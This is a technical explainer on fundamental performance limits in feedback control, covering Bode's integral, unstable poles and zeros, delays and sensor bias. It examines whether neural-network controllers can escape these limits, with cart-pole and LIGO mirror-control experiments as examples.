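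The human delay is less certain. Leong and Doyle take 0.3 seconds as typical for balancing by sight and think 0.2 is probably unrealistically fast. Åström assumes a neural lag of 0.07 seconds. His design rule is to keep pτ below about a third, which keeps the delay bound under 1.4. For a stick with its mass at the top, the length must then be at least roughly 100τ² metres, or half a metre at his figure for the lag. A camera system with a delay of 0.02 seconds could balance a 4 cm stick. At 0.3 seconds the rule would require a 9 m stick, but people can balance metre-long ones, so either their delay is shorter or they manage with smaller margins than the rule allows.

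Most of the delay seems to come from seeing rather than moving. Leong and Doyle illustrate this with a hand shaken in front of a still head, which looks blurred, while a still hand looks sharp when the head shakes at the same rate. The same eye muscles do the tracking in both cases, but they respond to a fast reflex from the inner ear when the head moves and rely on slower visual feedback when only the hand moves.

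### A bicycle and an aircraft

Balancing a rear-steered bicycle poses the same difficulty as balancing a stick while looking too low on it. In Automatic Control LTH's model, a bicycle and rider have an unstable pole at about 2.6 per second, the rate at which they topple. Unlike front steering, rear steering also introduces an unstable zero at V/a, where V is the speed and a = 0.3 m is the distance from the rear wheel to the centre of mass.

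At 5 m/s the zero is at about 17 per second and the bound is a comfortable 1.4. The bound rises to 2.3 at 2 m/s and 8.4 at 1 m/s, and at about 0.8 m/s the zero coincides with the pole. A rider who starts from rest has to pass through that speed. Åström quotes an account of a rear-steered motorcycle that the US Department of Transportation commissioned as a safe design, but that "no one could ride".

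Åström also applies the bound to the X-29, using a model with a pole at 6 and a zero at 26 per second. The minimum peak of |S| is 32/20 = 1.6. This matches the figure obtained earlier by a quite different argument, from Bode's integral with no low-frequency rejection.

He then converts the peak into a maximum phase margin of 36 degrees. This does not follow in general, because the phase margin depends on the distance from L to −1 only at frequencies where |L| = 1, and |S| may peak elsewhere. It is valid for a design like Stein's, in which |S| is equally high across the whole middle range.

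### Why the amplification cannot spread out

An unstable zero stops the designer from spreading the amplification thinly over a wide range of frequencies, which Bode's integral alone would allow. Freudenberg and Looze (1985), in *Right half plane poles and zeros and design tradeoffs in feedback systems*, expressed the limits from unstable poles and zeros as integrals of S and T. For a real zero q, the integral of S is

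(2/π) ∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| · q/(q² + ω²) dω = Σ ln|(q + pᵢ)/(q − pᵢ)|.

Bode's integral gives every frequency the same weight, so the total weight is infinite. Here the weight is (2/π)·q/(q² + ω²), which integrates to 1, so the left-hand side is a weighted average of ln|S|. Half the weight lies below q, and only about 6% lies above 10q. Amplification at very high frequencies adds almost nothing to the average, so it cannot offset rejection at low ones.

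The weights come from a property of harmonic functions, such as the steady temperature in a metal plate. The temperature at a point inside the plate is a weighted average of the temperatures along its edge, with nearby parts of the edge counting more. Similarly, if a stable transfer function has no zeros in the right half-plane, the logarithm of its magnitude at q is a weighted average of the logarithm on the imaginary axis. S has zeros at the unstable poles, so the proof first multiplies it by the factors (s + pᵢ)/(s − pᵢ), as in the derivation of the peak bound. This leaves |S| unchanged on the axis and produces the right-hand side at q. The result holds regardless of how fast L falls at high frequencies.

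A lower bound on the peak follows. Suppose the designer demands |S| ≤ α up to a frequency ω₁. Let w = (2/π) arctan(ω₁/q), the share of the weight below ω₁, and let c be the pole-zero bound |(q + p)/(q − p)|, or 1 for a stable plant. As Seron and colleagues show, the peak M then satisfies

M ≥ (1/α)^(w/(1−w)) · c^(1/(1−w)).

If the stable plant in the earlier example, with tenfold rejection up to 1 radian per second, also has an unstable zero at 10 radians per second, its sensitivity peak is at least 1.17. The minimum peak rises to 2.6 with the zero at 2 and to 10 with the zero at 1. These limits hold even if the hardware has unlimited bandwidth. For the stick watched at 0.8 m, requiring the same rejection raises the minimum peak from 2.8 to 3.8.

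A similar formula holds for T at each unstable pole, with p in place of q in the weight. For a single real pole and zero, the weighted average of ln|T| equals pτ + ln|(p + q)/(p − q)|. A designer wants |T| small at high frequencies, where sensors are noisy and models are poor. But if |T| starts to fall at too low a frequency, little of the weight lies below that frequency, so |T| has to be very large there. Looze and Freudenberg (1991), in *Limitations of feedback properties imposed by open-loop right half plane poles*, derived a lower bound on the peak of |T| for unstable plants from an integral constraint of this type. In an example by Seron and colleagues with no zero or delay, keeping the peak of |T| below √2 requires a bandwidth of at least p, where bandwidth means the frequency at which |T| has dropped to 1/√2. A stable plant has no such constraint on T, since T = 0 when the controller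 does nothing.

An unstable pole thus sets a minimum speed for the loop, and an unstable zero sets a maximum. Schuster's rules of thumb are that |L| should fall through 1 at a frequency above 2p and below q/2. A plant with both an unstable pole and an unstable zero can satisfy both rules only if q > 4p. For the metre-long stick, this means watching a point within 6 cm of the top.

### First the wrong way

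An unstable zero is also visible in the plant's movements. Suppose the target jumps by one unit and the output y(t) then settles at the new value. Since T is zero at q, so is the integral

∫₀^∞ e^(−qt) y(t) dt = 0.

The weight e^(−qt) is always positive, so y must be negative for part of the time. Seron and colleagues derive from this a minimum undershoot of (1 − ε)/(e^(qt_s) − 1), where t_s is the time y takes to settle within a fraction ε of its final value. Suppose the watched point is 0.7 m up the stick, and someone wants to move it 10 cm to the right and have it settle within 5% in half a second. The point must first go at least 0.6 cm to the left, or at least 4.4 cm if it has to settle in 0.2 seconds.

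An unstable pole causes overshoot in a similar way, because the integral of e^(−pt) times the error must be zero. Here a slower response makes the overshoot worse. If the stick's response rises no faster than a straight line that reaches the target after 0.2 seconds, it overshoots by at least 51%, and if the line takes 0.5 seconds, by at least 263%.

The overshoot, however, is unavoidable only if the controller uses just the difference between target and measurement. A controller that processes the two separately can introduce a new target gradually. Taghavian (2025), in *Fundamental limitations of monotonic tracking systems*, shows that such a controller can move the output to its new value without overshoot or undershoot if and only if the plant has no real zero that is positive or at the origin. The controller's structure can therefore remove the overshoot, but not the wrong-way movement.

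When the target changes suddenly, an unstable zero worsens tracking about as much as a delay does. For stable plants and a controller that may use unlimited force, Schuster gives the smallest possible integral of the squared error as τ for a delay of τ and 2/q for a zero at q. By this measure, watching the stick 10 cm below the top is equivalent to reacting 0.2 seconds late, and the table gives nearly the same bound for each, 2.0 and 1.9.

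Delay also limits feedback control of stable plants. In the same ideal case with a delay of τ seconds, S = 1 − e^(−sτ), whose magnitude first reaches 1 at about 1.05/τ radians per second. For a delay of 0.2 seconds, this is 5.2 radians per second, or a little under one cycle per second.

### A gauge that reads high

An integrating plant, such as the tank, is on the boundary between stable and unstable. Its pole is at s = 0, on the imaginary axis, so the interpolation constraint applies at an actual frequency, namely zero, where L is infinite and T is exactly 1.

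A constant sensor bias passes in full to the output of any integrating plant under any stabilising linear controller. Suppose the gauge on the tank reads 2 cm too high. The level is constant only when the net inflow is zero, and a linear controller holds the net inflow at zero only when the gauge shows the target, so the water settles 2 cm below the target. A higher gain gets it there sooner, and a more sophisticated controller may get it there more smoothly, but neither changes the final error.

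The stick on its cart integrates as well, because nothing pulls the cart back to the middle. A camera misaligned by 2 cm shifts the cart and stick together by 2 cm. The stick stays upright, so the error is harmless until the cart comes near the end of its track.

This is also a minimum for observation perturbations. An adversary allowed to shift the measurement by up to ε at every step can hold an integrating plant ε away from its target by keeping the shift constant, without knowing anything about the controller.

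If the plant does not integrate, the designer can choose how much of the bias reaches the output. Suppose the tank leaks in proportion to its level, so that P = 1/(s + a), and the controller is a single gain K. At zero frequency, T = K/(a + K) and S = a/(a + K), so a low gain passes less of the bias but also rejects less of a constant disturbance. Many designers add an integrator to the controller to eliminate constant errors. This brings T back to 1, so the full bias reaches the output, as it does in the tank without a leak, where the plant itself integrates.

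### Changing the hardware

The limits from zeros and delays are easier to relax than those from poles. Åström points out that an engineer can change a zero or a delay by moving or adding a sensor or actuator, but changing a pole means redesigning the plant.

Sometimes the best change is to weaken the disturbance before it reaches the measured output. The lecture slides *Performance Limitations in SISO Systems* give the example of a 10 m³ tank in which a strong base neutralises a strong acid. The pH must stay between 6 and 8 even though the acid flow varies. Because the acid is so concentrated, feedback would have to work at frequencies up to 2,500 radians per second, but the pH meter's 10-second delay limits it to about 0.1 radians per second.

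No controller can make up for a factor of 25,000. A single tank large enough to smooth out the disturbance would hold 250,000 m³, which the slides compare to a supertanker. Four tanks in series, each holding about 4 m³ and with its own controller, would also be enough.

| Limit | Plant property that causes it | Hardware change that relaxes it |
|---|---|---|
| The loop must be fast enough: \|T\| has to stay near or above 1 up to roughly p | Unstable pole p | Redesign the plant to be less unstable, for example with a longer stick or a centre of gravity further forward |
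| The output first moves the wrong way, and rejection below q causes amplification near q | Unstable zero q | Move the sensor or actuator, or add another |
| Peaks of \|S\| and \|T\| are at least \|q + p\|/\|q − p\| | Unstable pole and unstable zero close together | Move the sensor until q is above 4p, or slow the unstable pole |
| Peaks of \|S\| and \|T\| are at least e^(pτ) | Unstable pole with delay τ | Use a faster sensor, computer or actuator, or slow the unstable pole |
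| Feedback rejects disturbances only up to about 1/τ | Delay τ | Shorten the delay, or smooth the disturbance with buffer tanks or dampers |
| A constant sensor bias reaches the output in full | Integrating plant | Use a more accurate sensor, or a second one to calibrate the first |

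## Can a nonlinear controller such as a neural network escape these limits?

Bode's integral and the interpolation constraints assume a linear controller, because only a linear controller has a transfer function. Neural networks are nonlinear, so the proofs do not directly cover them. A few of the limits disappear when the controller is nonlinear, but most remain because they come from the plant's dynamics and from the limited information available to the controller at each moment.

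### Small signals

Near an operating point, a smooth policy behaves almost linearly. If the policy is u = π(y), a small change in the measurement y changes the command by that amount times the policy's derivative, and engineers can compute this derivative from the network's weights. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, give a formula for networks of the form

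η = φ(Wη + Uy + b), u = Ky + Vη + d,

where η is the vector of hidden values and φ is the activation function. Ordinary layered networks are a special case. The local gain is K + V(I − DW)⁻¹DU, where D is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of φ at the current point.

This local gain takes the place of C, or a local transfer function does if the policy has memory. The linearised loop has its own S and T, and Bode's integral and the interpolation constraints still apply to them. Adding weights to the network or training it for longer changes the shape of |S| but not the value the integral must have for a given set of unstable poles.

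The full loop's worst-case gain also cannot be lower than the linearised loop's. As the worst disturbance for the linearised loop is scaled down, the full loop's response to it becomes nearly linear, and the ratio of output size to disturbance size approaches the linearised loop's worst-case gain. The full loop's worst-case gain is the maximum over disturbances of every size, including these small ones.

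Kinks are an exception. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is exactly linear, apart from a constant, within each region of its input space, but its gain jumps at the boundaries between regions. Suppose the tank's target level lies on a boundary, and the policy removes 60% of an excess but makes up 100% of a shortfall. The two gains differ however small the disturbance is, so the loop has no linearisation at the target level.

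Linearisation also gives no information about the response to large disturbances, which can be much worse. For example, suppose the unstable plant x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t) has an actuator limited to |u| ≤ 1. At x = 2, full effort (u = −1) only just holds the state there. Beyond 2, the state grows whatever the controller does, even if the loop handles small disturbances well.

### Worst-case energy gain

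Khargonekar and Poolla (1986), in *Uniformly optimal control of linear time-invariant plants*, removed the need for smoothness. They proved that when the plant is linear and time-invariant, nonlinear and time-varying controllers cannot achieve a lower worst-case gain than linear ones. Feintuch and Francis (1985), in *Uniformly optimal control of linear feedback systems*, had already shown that letting a controller vary over time brings no benefit for such plants. For a linear periodic controller, this is because the plant behaves the same at all times, so a designer can average the closed-loop response over all starting times in the period. Some time-invariant controller produces this average response, and its worst-case gain is no higher than the original controller's.

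Khargonekar and Poolla's theorem extends the earlier peak bounds to neural policies. If every linear controller has a peak |T| of at least 3.7 when it measures the stick at a point 30 cm below the top, then every neural policy that stabilises the same linear plant has a worst-case gain from sensor noise of at least 3.7. The theorem also covers requirements that vary with frequency, because a designer can express them by adding linear filters to the plant.

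The theorem covers only disturbances acting on a known plant. Khargonekar and Poolla found that nonlinear controllers can do better when a single controller has to tolerate errors in the plant model. Khargonekar, Poolla and Tannenbaum (1985) had already shown, in *Robust Control of Linear Time-Invariant Plants Using Periodic Compensation*, that periodically varying controllers are superior for a large class of such problems.

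For example, suppose the plant is x(t+1) = 2x(t) + b·u(t), where b is either +1 or −1 and the designer does not know which. No linear time-invariant controller, however complex, can stabilise both versions. If the controller's transfer function is −N/D, the closed-loop poles are the roots of (z − 2)D + N when b = +1 and of (z − 2)D − N when b = −1. If D is scaled so that its leading coefficient is positive, each polynomial must be positive at every real z above 1 to be stable. At z = 2 the polynomials equal N(2) and −N(2), which cannot both be positive.

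A controller that alternates between u = −2x and u = +2x stabilises both versions. One of the two steps has the correct sign and sends x to zero. The other multiplies x by four, so the error can reach five times the largest disturbance. A controller with memory can do better by inferring the sign of b from the plant's response to its first input and then using only the correct rule. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, could learn to do this.

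The advantage of a nonlinear controller depends on what the designer doesn't know about the system. Georgiou, Pascoal and Khargonekar (1987), in *Nonlinear Time-Varying Controllers for Uniform Stabilization*, found no benefit from nonlinear or time-varying controllers for certain problems with unstructured uncertainty, where the designer knows roughly how large the model error is but nothing about its form.

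### Disturbances with a size limit at every instant

Observation perturbations, like many physical disturbances, are usually limited in size at every step rather than in total energy. *Attenuation of Persistent L∞-Bounded Disturbances for Nonlinear Systems* (Lu and Doyle, 1995) notes, in its review of earlier results, that a nonlinear controller can be strictly better than every linear one against such disturbances.

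The designer here wants to minimise the largest output that any disturbance within the limit can cause. When the controller can measure the plant's whole state, the best linear controllers may need memory, with no general bound on how much. Shamma (1993), in *A connection between viability theory and l1 optimal control*, proved that a continuous nonlinear controller without memory can do as well.

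The proof shows that such a controller exists but does not construct it. The idea is to look for a set of states that the controller can keep the plant inside. At every state in this set, at least one action keeps the next state in the set, whatever the disturbance. The controller only has to choose one such action for each state, so it needs no memory. The actions need not be proportional to the state.

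This is consistent with the scaling argument, because a smooth controller still has a linearisation, and for tiny disturbances the ratio of output to disturbance obeys the linear limit. But tiny disturbances produce tiny outputs, which don't matter if the designer cares only about the largest output. A nonlinear controller can therefore be designed for disturbances close to the maximum allowed size. Lu and Doyle point out that, for nonlinear loops, minimising the largest output is a different problem from minimising the gain.

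Other limits on bounded disturbances hold for every possible controller. Suppose the tank's gauge may be wrong by up to 2 cm in either direction. In one tank, the water is 2 cm too low and the gauge reads 2 cm too high. In another, the water is 2 cm too high and the gauge reads 2 cm too low. Both gauges show the target level, so any controller will act identically on both tanks, even if it is trained, has memory or uses random actions. The levels therefore stay 4 cm apart, and at every moment at least one of them is 2 cm or more from the target.

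The same argument works for delay. Imagine two metre-long sticks, both watched at the top, starting in almost the same position. The gap between them grows as e^(pt), with p ≈ 3.28 per second for the stick that Xu and colleagues simulated. If the sensor can be wrong by up to ε, an adversary can make the sticks look identical until the gap reaches 2ε. A controller with a delay of 0.2 seconds then treats them identically for another 0.2 seconds, during which the gap grows by a factor of e^(pτ) ≈ 1.9. One of the sticks must therefore end up at least 1.9ε from its target. The linear bound on the peak of |T| contains the same factor, but this argument depends on no property of the controller except its delay.

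### The part of a disturbance that the past does not predict

Information theory leads to limits of this kind for random disturbances. Its central quantity, entropy, measures how spread out a random quantity is. If a quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere in an interval of width W, its entropy h is log₂ W, so 2^h equals the width. For other distributions, 2^h can serve as an effective width.

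Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, write the error at step k as e_k = z_k + d_k, where d_k is the disturbance and z_k is the combined effect of the plant and the controller. The loop has at least one step of delay, so z_k depends only on the starting conditions and on earlier disturbances. Anyone who knew this past could calculate z_k exactly, and only d_k would remain uncertain. So

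h(e_k) ≥ h(e_k | past) = h(z_k + d_k | past) = h(d_k | past).

The inequality holds because knowing more cannot increase the average uncertainty. The last equality holds because adding a known number to d_k shifts its distribution without changing its shape. The conditional entropy h(d_k | past) is the uncertainty about the current disturbance that remains once all the earlier ones are known.

Fang and Zhu turn this into a limit on the size of the error by using the fact that a Gaussian distribution has the most entropy for a given mean square. The mean square of e_k is therefore at least 2^(2h)/(2πe), where h is the conditional entropy and the e in the denominator is Euler's number. Similarly, the largest possible error is at least 2^h/2, or half the effective width.

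These limits assume only that the loop has the delay and that the disturbance is independent of the starting conditions, so the plant and the controller can both be nonlinear. Fang and Zhu explicitly apply the result to reinforcement learning and deep learning. A large enough network can approximate almost any function from measurements to commands, but the limits apply to all of those functions.

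For white Gaussian noise, where each value is independent of the ones before it, the conditional entropy is ½ log₂(2πeσ²) and the limit on the mean square error is σ². This equals the mean square of the noise, so feedback cannot make the error smaller than the noise. In the tank, if the unplanned inflow is white noise, the level just after each inflow must vary at least as much as the inflow does. The controller with k = 1 leaves x(t+1) = d(t), which achieves this minimum, so no neural network can do better.

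Feedback can help when disturbances persist. Suppose each minute's inflow is ρ times the previous one plus fresh white noise. The controller can work out the last inflow from the readings, predict the next one and cancel the predicted amount, which leaves only the noise. The typical size of the error is then √(1 − ρ²) times that of the inflow.

| Inflow to the tank | Smallest error with a linear controller | Smallest error with any controller |
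|---|---|---|
| White Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.9 | 44% | 44% |
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.99 | 14% | 14% |
| d(t+1) = 1 − 2d(t)² | 100% | 0% |

(The percentages compare the root-mean-square level error with the root-mean-square inflow.)

In the last row, the inflow follows a fixed rule but looks random. Starting from 0.3, it goes 0.82, −0.34, 0.76, −0.16, 0.95. Over the long run, values any number of steps apart have zero correlation, so the spectrum is flat, like that of white noise. A linear controller can exploit only correlations, so it gains nothing. A nonlinear controller can square the last inflow to calculate the next one exactly and hold the level at the target.

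This is a real advantage of nonlinear control, but it is possible only because the disturbance isn't Gaussian. The best prediction of a Gaussian disturbance from its past is always linear. On real hardware, the amount a neural policy could gain this way depends on how much nonlinear structure the wind, waves or vibrations have that is not captured by their spectrum.

### Unstable plants and entropy

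The limit so far does not depend on how unstable the plant is. The link to Bode's integral comes from earlier work, which *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Discrete-Time Control and Filtering Limitations* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2023) summarises. Zang and Iglesias showed that, in a linear loop, Bode's integral equals the difference between the entropy rates of two signals in the loop. An entropy rate measures the new randomness in a signal at each step. Martins and Dahleh then derived inequalities for entropy and information that relate such signals to the plant's instability. These inequalities give a Bode-like integral when the loop is linear and stationary (its statistics do not change over time).

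If a mode of an unstable plant grows by a factor of |λ| per step, it amplifies any uncertainty about its starting value by the same factor. To keep the state bounded, the control signal must carry at least log₂|λ| bits per step about that starting value. For the metre-long stick, the minimum rate is p/ln 2, or about 4.7 bits per second.

Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, add this requirement to their earlier limit. The disturbance acts at the input of a linear plant, and e_k is the total input, control plus disturbance. For any causal controller that stabilises the plant, the long-run lower limit on the size of e_k is multiplied by the product of the magnitudes of the unstable poles. The magnetic levitation system has one unstable pole, of magnitude 1.2214, so if the disturbance is white Gaussian noise, the total input must be at least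 22% larger than the disturbance, whether the controller is a single gain or a neural network. Bode's integral gave the same 22% for linear controllers, as an average over frequency.

A single gain can achieve this minimum. For a plant x(t+1) = λx(t) + e(t), the feedback u = −(λ − 1/λ)x gives S = (z − λ)/(z − 1/λ). This has magnitude |λ| at every frequency, so the loop amplifies all disturbances equally, by 22% when λ = 1.2214. No neural policy can achieve a smaller mean-square input on this plant under white Gaussian noise.

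Fang and Zhu prove a similar result for the plant's output, where the factor is the product of the magnitudes of the unstable zeros. For example, if a sampled plant has one unstable zero of magnitude 1.5, the lower limit on its output is 50% higher than if the zero had magnitude 1 or less.

They also conclude that the best controller must be nonlinear when the disturbance is Gaussian and the designer minimises something other than the mean square, such as the largest error. This seems wrong as a general claim, because they assume that some controller reaches the entropy limit, which is not always possible. For example, with a stable plant and white Gaussian noise at its input, anything the controller adds is independent of the current noise, and adding an independent signal cannot reduce the average of |e|^p for any p ≥ 1. The best controller for keeping e small therefore does nothing, and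 such a controller is linear.

There is also a version in continuous time. A nonlinear controller has no S, but engineers can still measure how strongly the loop's input varies at each frequency and compare it with the disturbance at that frequency. Wan, Li and Hovakimyan (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Continuous-Time Linear Control Systems*, use the square root of the ratio of the two power spectra, which equals |S| when the controller is linear. If R(ω) is this quantity, then

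∫₀^∞ ln R(ω) dω ≥ π Σ Re(pᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unstable poles of the plant. This is Bode's formula with an inequality sign, and it holds for nonlinear controllers if the signals are stationary and the disturbance is Gaussian. Under those conditions, a nonlinear controller can do worse than a linear one by this measure but cannot get below the right-hand side. When the signals are not stationary the integral may be undefined, and Wan and colleagues use rates of information flow in its place.

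### Forecasts, sensors and speed

An engineer can also get around a limit by changing the problem, most simply by giving the controller a measurement of the disturbance before it arrives. If a meter upstream of the tank measures the next minute's inflow, the controller can set u(t) = −x(t) − d(t), and the level never leaves the target. This method drops the classical assumption that the controller receives information about a disturbance only through its effect on the measured output. It also works with a linear controller.

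An imperfect forecast helps more the more information it adds. With white Gaussian inflow, a forecast that explains 90% of the variance leaves an error whose standard deviation is √0.1, or about 32%, of the inflow's. The forecast enters the entropy limit as part of the past, which reduces the conditional entropy.

Advance notice also makes wrong-way responses smaller. In the earlier example, where a point 0.7 m up the stick has to move 10 cm, a controller with one second's notice and unlimited force can cut the wrong-way movement to 0.03 cm. The weighted integral of the movement must still be zero, but early movement is weighted so heavily that a very small amount in the wrong direction is enough to cancel the rest.

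The hardware changes described earlier, such as better sensors and actuators, leave every theorem intact and change only the numbers that go into it.

If the plant is nonlinear, a controller may do something similar without new hardware. The linear bounds assume fixed poles and zeros, but a nonlinear plant's poles and zeros depend on its operating point. The rear-steered bicycle is hardest to balance at low speed, so a controller that also sets the speed can minimize the time spent at low speed. The peak bound still applies at each speed, and Fang and Zhu's basic entropy limit applies throughout because it doesn't assume a linear plant.

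### Reset control

Some limits on the shape of a response depend heavily on linearity. Suppose the rate of change of a tank's level equals the pump's command u, and the controller contains an integrator to eliminate constant errors. If the controller is linear, stabilises the loop and uses only the difference between target and measurement, then S has a double zero at s = 0. The integral of the error over time after a step change of target must therefore be zero, so the level must overshoot.

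A reset controller avoids this by resetting its integrator to zero whenever the error reaches zero. Let x be the level minus the target, and let the controller be a pure integrator, so that u changes at the rate −x. If the level starts 1 cm too low, then without a reset x = −cos t, and the level swings forever between 1 cm below and 1 cm above the target. The reset sets u to zero at t = π/2, when the level first reaches the target, so the level stays there. The reset makes the controller nonlinear, and it is too abrupt for the linearisation argument to apply.

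But the reset also erases the correction the integrator has built up. With a constant unplanned inflow c, the pump has to keep removing c to hold the level steady. Each reset sets the pump's command back to zero, so the level rises, falls back to the target and rises again, following x = c|sin t|. On average, the level is about 0.64c too high. A linear controller with an integrator and a proportional term would bring this error to zero.

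### Actuator limits

A linear controller that never commands more than the actuator can deliver needs a gain low enough for the largest state it will encounter, and it has the same low gain near the target. Calafiore and El Ghaoui prove that a very small neural network can outperform every such controller.

Their plant is the one above, x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t) with |u| ≤ 1, and its starting state is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The cost is the expected sum of β^t·x(t)², where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. They allow the linear controllers any finite amount of memory, but memory doesn't help with the first move, which must have the form u = d + κx. This move stays within the actuator limit for every starting state only if |d| + |κ| ≤ 1. Under that constraint, u = −x minimizes the expected squared state after one step, which is then 1/12. Since later costs cannot be negative,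 every linear controller has a total cost of at least 1/3 + β/12.

The network has two ReLUs and computes u = −1.5x, clipped to the range from −1 to 1. It brings the state to zero in one step if |x| ≤ 2/3 and in two steps otherwise. Its cost is 1/3 + β/36. The 1/3 comes from the starting state and no controller can affect it, so the network has at most a third of the cost that control can influence. If the designer also adds a penalty of r·u² for control effort, the network still has the lower cost when r is below 8β/(32 + 9β), or about 0.195 for β = 1.

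Calafiore and El Ghaoui give a general test for the same advantage on other linear plants. It compares a guaranteed upper limit on the network's cost with the lowest cost achievable with a linear first move. They also note that no such result can show that networks beat all nonlinear controllers, since the networks they study are themselves nonlinear controllers.

The theorem does not conflict with Bode's integral or the entropy limits, because the only uncertainty is in the starting state. The network can keep its advantage when a small disturbance of up to δ also acts at every step. The linear rule u = −x then lets the error reach 2δ, while the network keeps it within δ once the starting error has died away. No controller can do better than δ against an unpredictable disturbance.

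This result is weaker evidence about neural networks than it may seem. On hardware that clips commands at ±1, an ordinary linear gain of 1.5 would produce exactly the same inputs as the network at every step. The comparison excludes this gain because its commands sometimes exceed the actuator's limits.

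## What happens when learned controllers meet these limits in experiments?

If the limits apply to neural policies, balancing a pole should be harder for a trained network that observes a lower point on the pole. Xu and colleagues tested this on their simulated cart and pole. They hid the upper part of the pole and had controllers balance it by observing the highest visible point.

### A stick seen through a camera

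The cart rolls towards and away from the camera, so the measurement is the distance from the camera to the watched point. Some controllers received the exact distance, while others received an estimate that a separate neural network made from depth or colour images. The typical error was 0.03% of the full range of distances with depth images and 0.25% with colour images. Given how far the cart could roll and the pole could tilt, these errors are about 0.5 mm and 4 mm.

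The first kind of controller was a neural policy that took the last 200 distances as input. Its reward was one point for each step the pole stayed up, to a maximum of 500, and training lasted up to 10,000 episodes. The second kind was a linear H-infinity controller. Xu and colleagues fitted a linear model to recorded motions of the cart and pole, then computed a controller that keeps the worst-case gain low while allowing for some error in the model.

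The table lists their results next to the minimum peak of |T| at 50 readings a second. Each result is the average reward, followed by the share of episodes that lasted all 500 steps.

| Height of watched point | Minimum peak of \|T\| | Neural, exact | Neural, depth | Neural, colour | H-infinity, exact | H-infinity, depth | H-infinity, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.0 | 500, 100% | 500, 100% | 420, 58% | 380, 76% | 396, 66% | 361, 35% |
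| 0.9 m | 2.1 | 500, 100% | 500, 99% | 252, 1% | 296, 57% | 241, 41% | 229, 31% |
| 0.8 m | 2.9 | 500, 100% | 471, 69% | 125, 0% | 127, 26% | 90, 0% | 24, 0% |
| 0.7 m | 3.9 | 89, 0% | 93, 0% | 81, 0% | 14, 0% | 4, 0% | 6, 0% |

Both kinds of controller did worse as the watched point moved down, and measurement errors reduced performance more when the point was lower. Replacing exact distances with colour images cut the neural policy's success rate from 100% to 58% with the point at 1.0 m, but from 100% to 1% at 0.9 m. This pattern is expected if the loop multiplies measurement errors by a larger factor as the point moves down.

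But the bound does not explain how large the effect was. At 0.8 m, a controller could meet the bound while turning a 4 mm error into a sway of about 12 mm, on a track with 600 mm of room each way. The neural policy with colour images failed every time at that height, so its |T| was probably far above the minimum, or something else went wrong.

The results with exact distances at 0.7 m are even harder to attribute to the bound, because there was no measurement error to amplify. In principle, a controller with exact readings and a good model can work out the cart's position, the pole's tilt and both speeds from a few successive readings, then do whatever the successful policy did at 1.0 m. Such a controller would be sensitive to small errors in its model, which may be partly why training did not find one. Xu and colleagues suggest another reason. When the plant is hard to control, only nearly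 optimal policies keep the pole up long enough to earn a useful reward, so the learning algorithm has little information to learn from. In their training curves, the neural policy did learn more slowly at lower heights and with noisier images.

The neural policy usually beat the H-infinity controller, even though H-infinity design directly targets a low worst-case gain. This does not contradict the theorem that, for a linear plant, no nonlinear controller can achieve a lower worst-case gain than the best linear one. The H-infinity controllers mostly failed because of where the pole started, not because of their worst-case gain. They balanced the pole perfectly when it started close to upright but lost it almost at once when it started further away. At 0.9 m with camera images, half the episodes ended within three steps, while at least a quarter ran to the end. Even when both modelling and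 control used exact distances, these controllers recovered only from initial tilts of up to about 7 degrees at 1.0 m and 5 degrees at 0.7 m. The neural policy could recover from a wider range of starting positions.

A neural network may not be necessary for that advantage. The H-infinity method reached its best performance after a few hundred data points. Xu and colleagues think a slightly richer model, such as a piecewise linear one, combined with a controller that switches gains between regions, could match the neural policy's range with much less data.

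Success rate is therefore only indirect evidence about |T|. With exact distances, the neural policy got the maximum score at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 m, even though the minimum peak of |T| nearly tripled. A policy that hardly sways can also score badly if it cannot recover from a large initial tilt. An experimenter could test |T| directly by adding a small sine wave to the measured distance and recording how far the watched point moves, one frequency at a time.

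Xu and colleagues say the earlier experiment closest to theirs is in *The driver and the engineer* (2020), by Natalie Bernat and others. Bernat and colleagues varied the plant instead of the sensor, making it more unstable or harder for the controller to influence, and studied how this affects the amount of data that two learning methods need. One method adjusts the controller by trial and error, and the other fits a model and then treats it as exact. Together the two studies link the classical measures of difficulty to how hard a controller is to learn, which none of the theorems address.

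### Holding LIGO's mirrors still

A learned controller at the LIGO observatory in Livingston, Louisiana, gives more direct evidence, because the experimenters measured signals at each frequency. LIGO detects gravitational waves by using laser light to compare the lengths of two 4 km arms. Even a strong wave has the same effect as moving a mirror by about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, roughly 13 orders of magnitude less than the ground moves. The mirrors hang from chains of pendulums, which filter out most ground motion above 10 Hz. Feedback has to keep the mirrors aligned below about 3 Hz.

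*Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (Buchli, Tracey and colleagues, 2025) addresses the hardest of these alignment loops, which controls a pattern of mirror tilt called common hard pitch. The laser light in the arms is so strong that its pressure twists the mirrors and makes this mode unstable at about 2 Hz. The angle sensor works well up to a few hertz, but between 10 and 30 Hz its noise is orders of magnitude larger than the mirrors' real motion, so any response to the sensor in that band only shakes the mirrors. Observations in the same band could reveal mergers of heavier black holes and give earlier warning of colliding neutron stars.

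The loop therefore needs a small |S| below 3 Hz and a very small |T| from 10 Hz up, which leaves only about a factor of three in frequency for the loop gain to fall. A steeper fall adds more phase lag and brings the loop closer to instability. After more than a decade of improvements, LIGO's linear controller has a phase margin of only 15 to 20 degrees. That puts the peak of |S| at 2.9 or higher, well above the usual limit of 2, and the controller still lets too much noise into the 10–30 Hz band.

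Deep Loop Shaping writes such requirements into a reinforcement learning reward. One filter picks out the pitch error below 3 Hz, and others pick out the control signal between 8 and 30 Hz. Another covers higher frequencies, where early policies sometimes produced unwanted activity. The training program converts each filter's output into a score between 0 and 1. For the best-performing policy, a filtered pitch error of 20 counts scored 0.95 and one of 300 counts scored 0.05 (counts are the arbitrary units of LIGO's control system). The reward at each step is the product of the scores, so a policy cannot make up for failing one requirement by doing very well on another.

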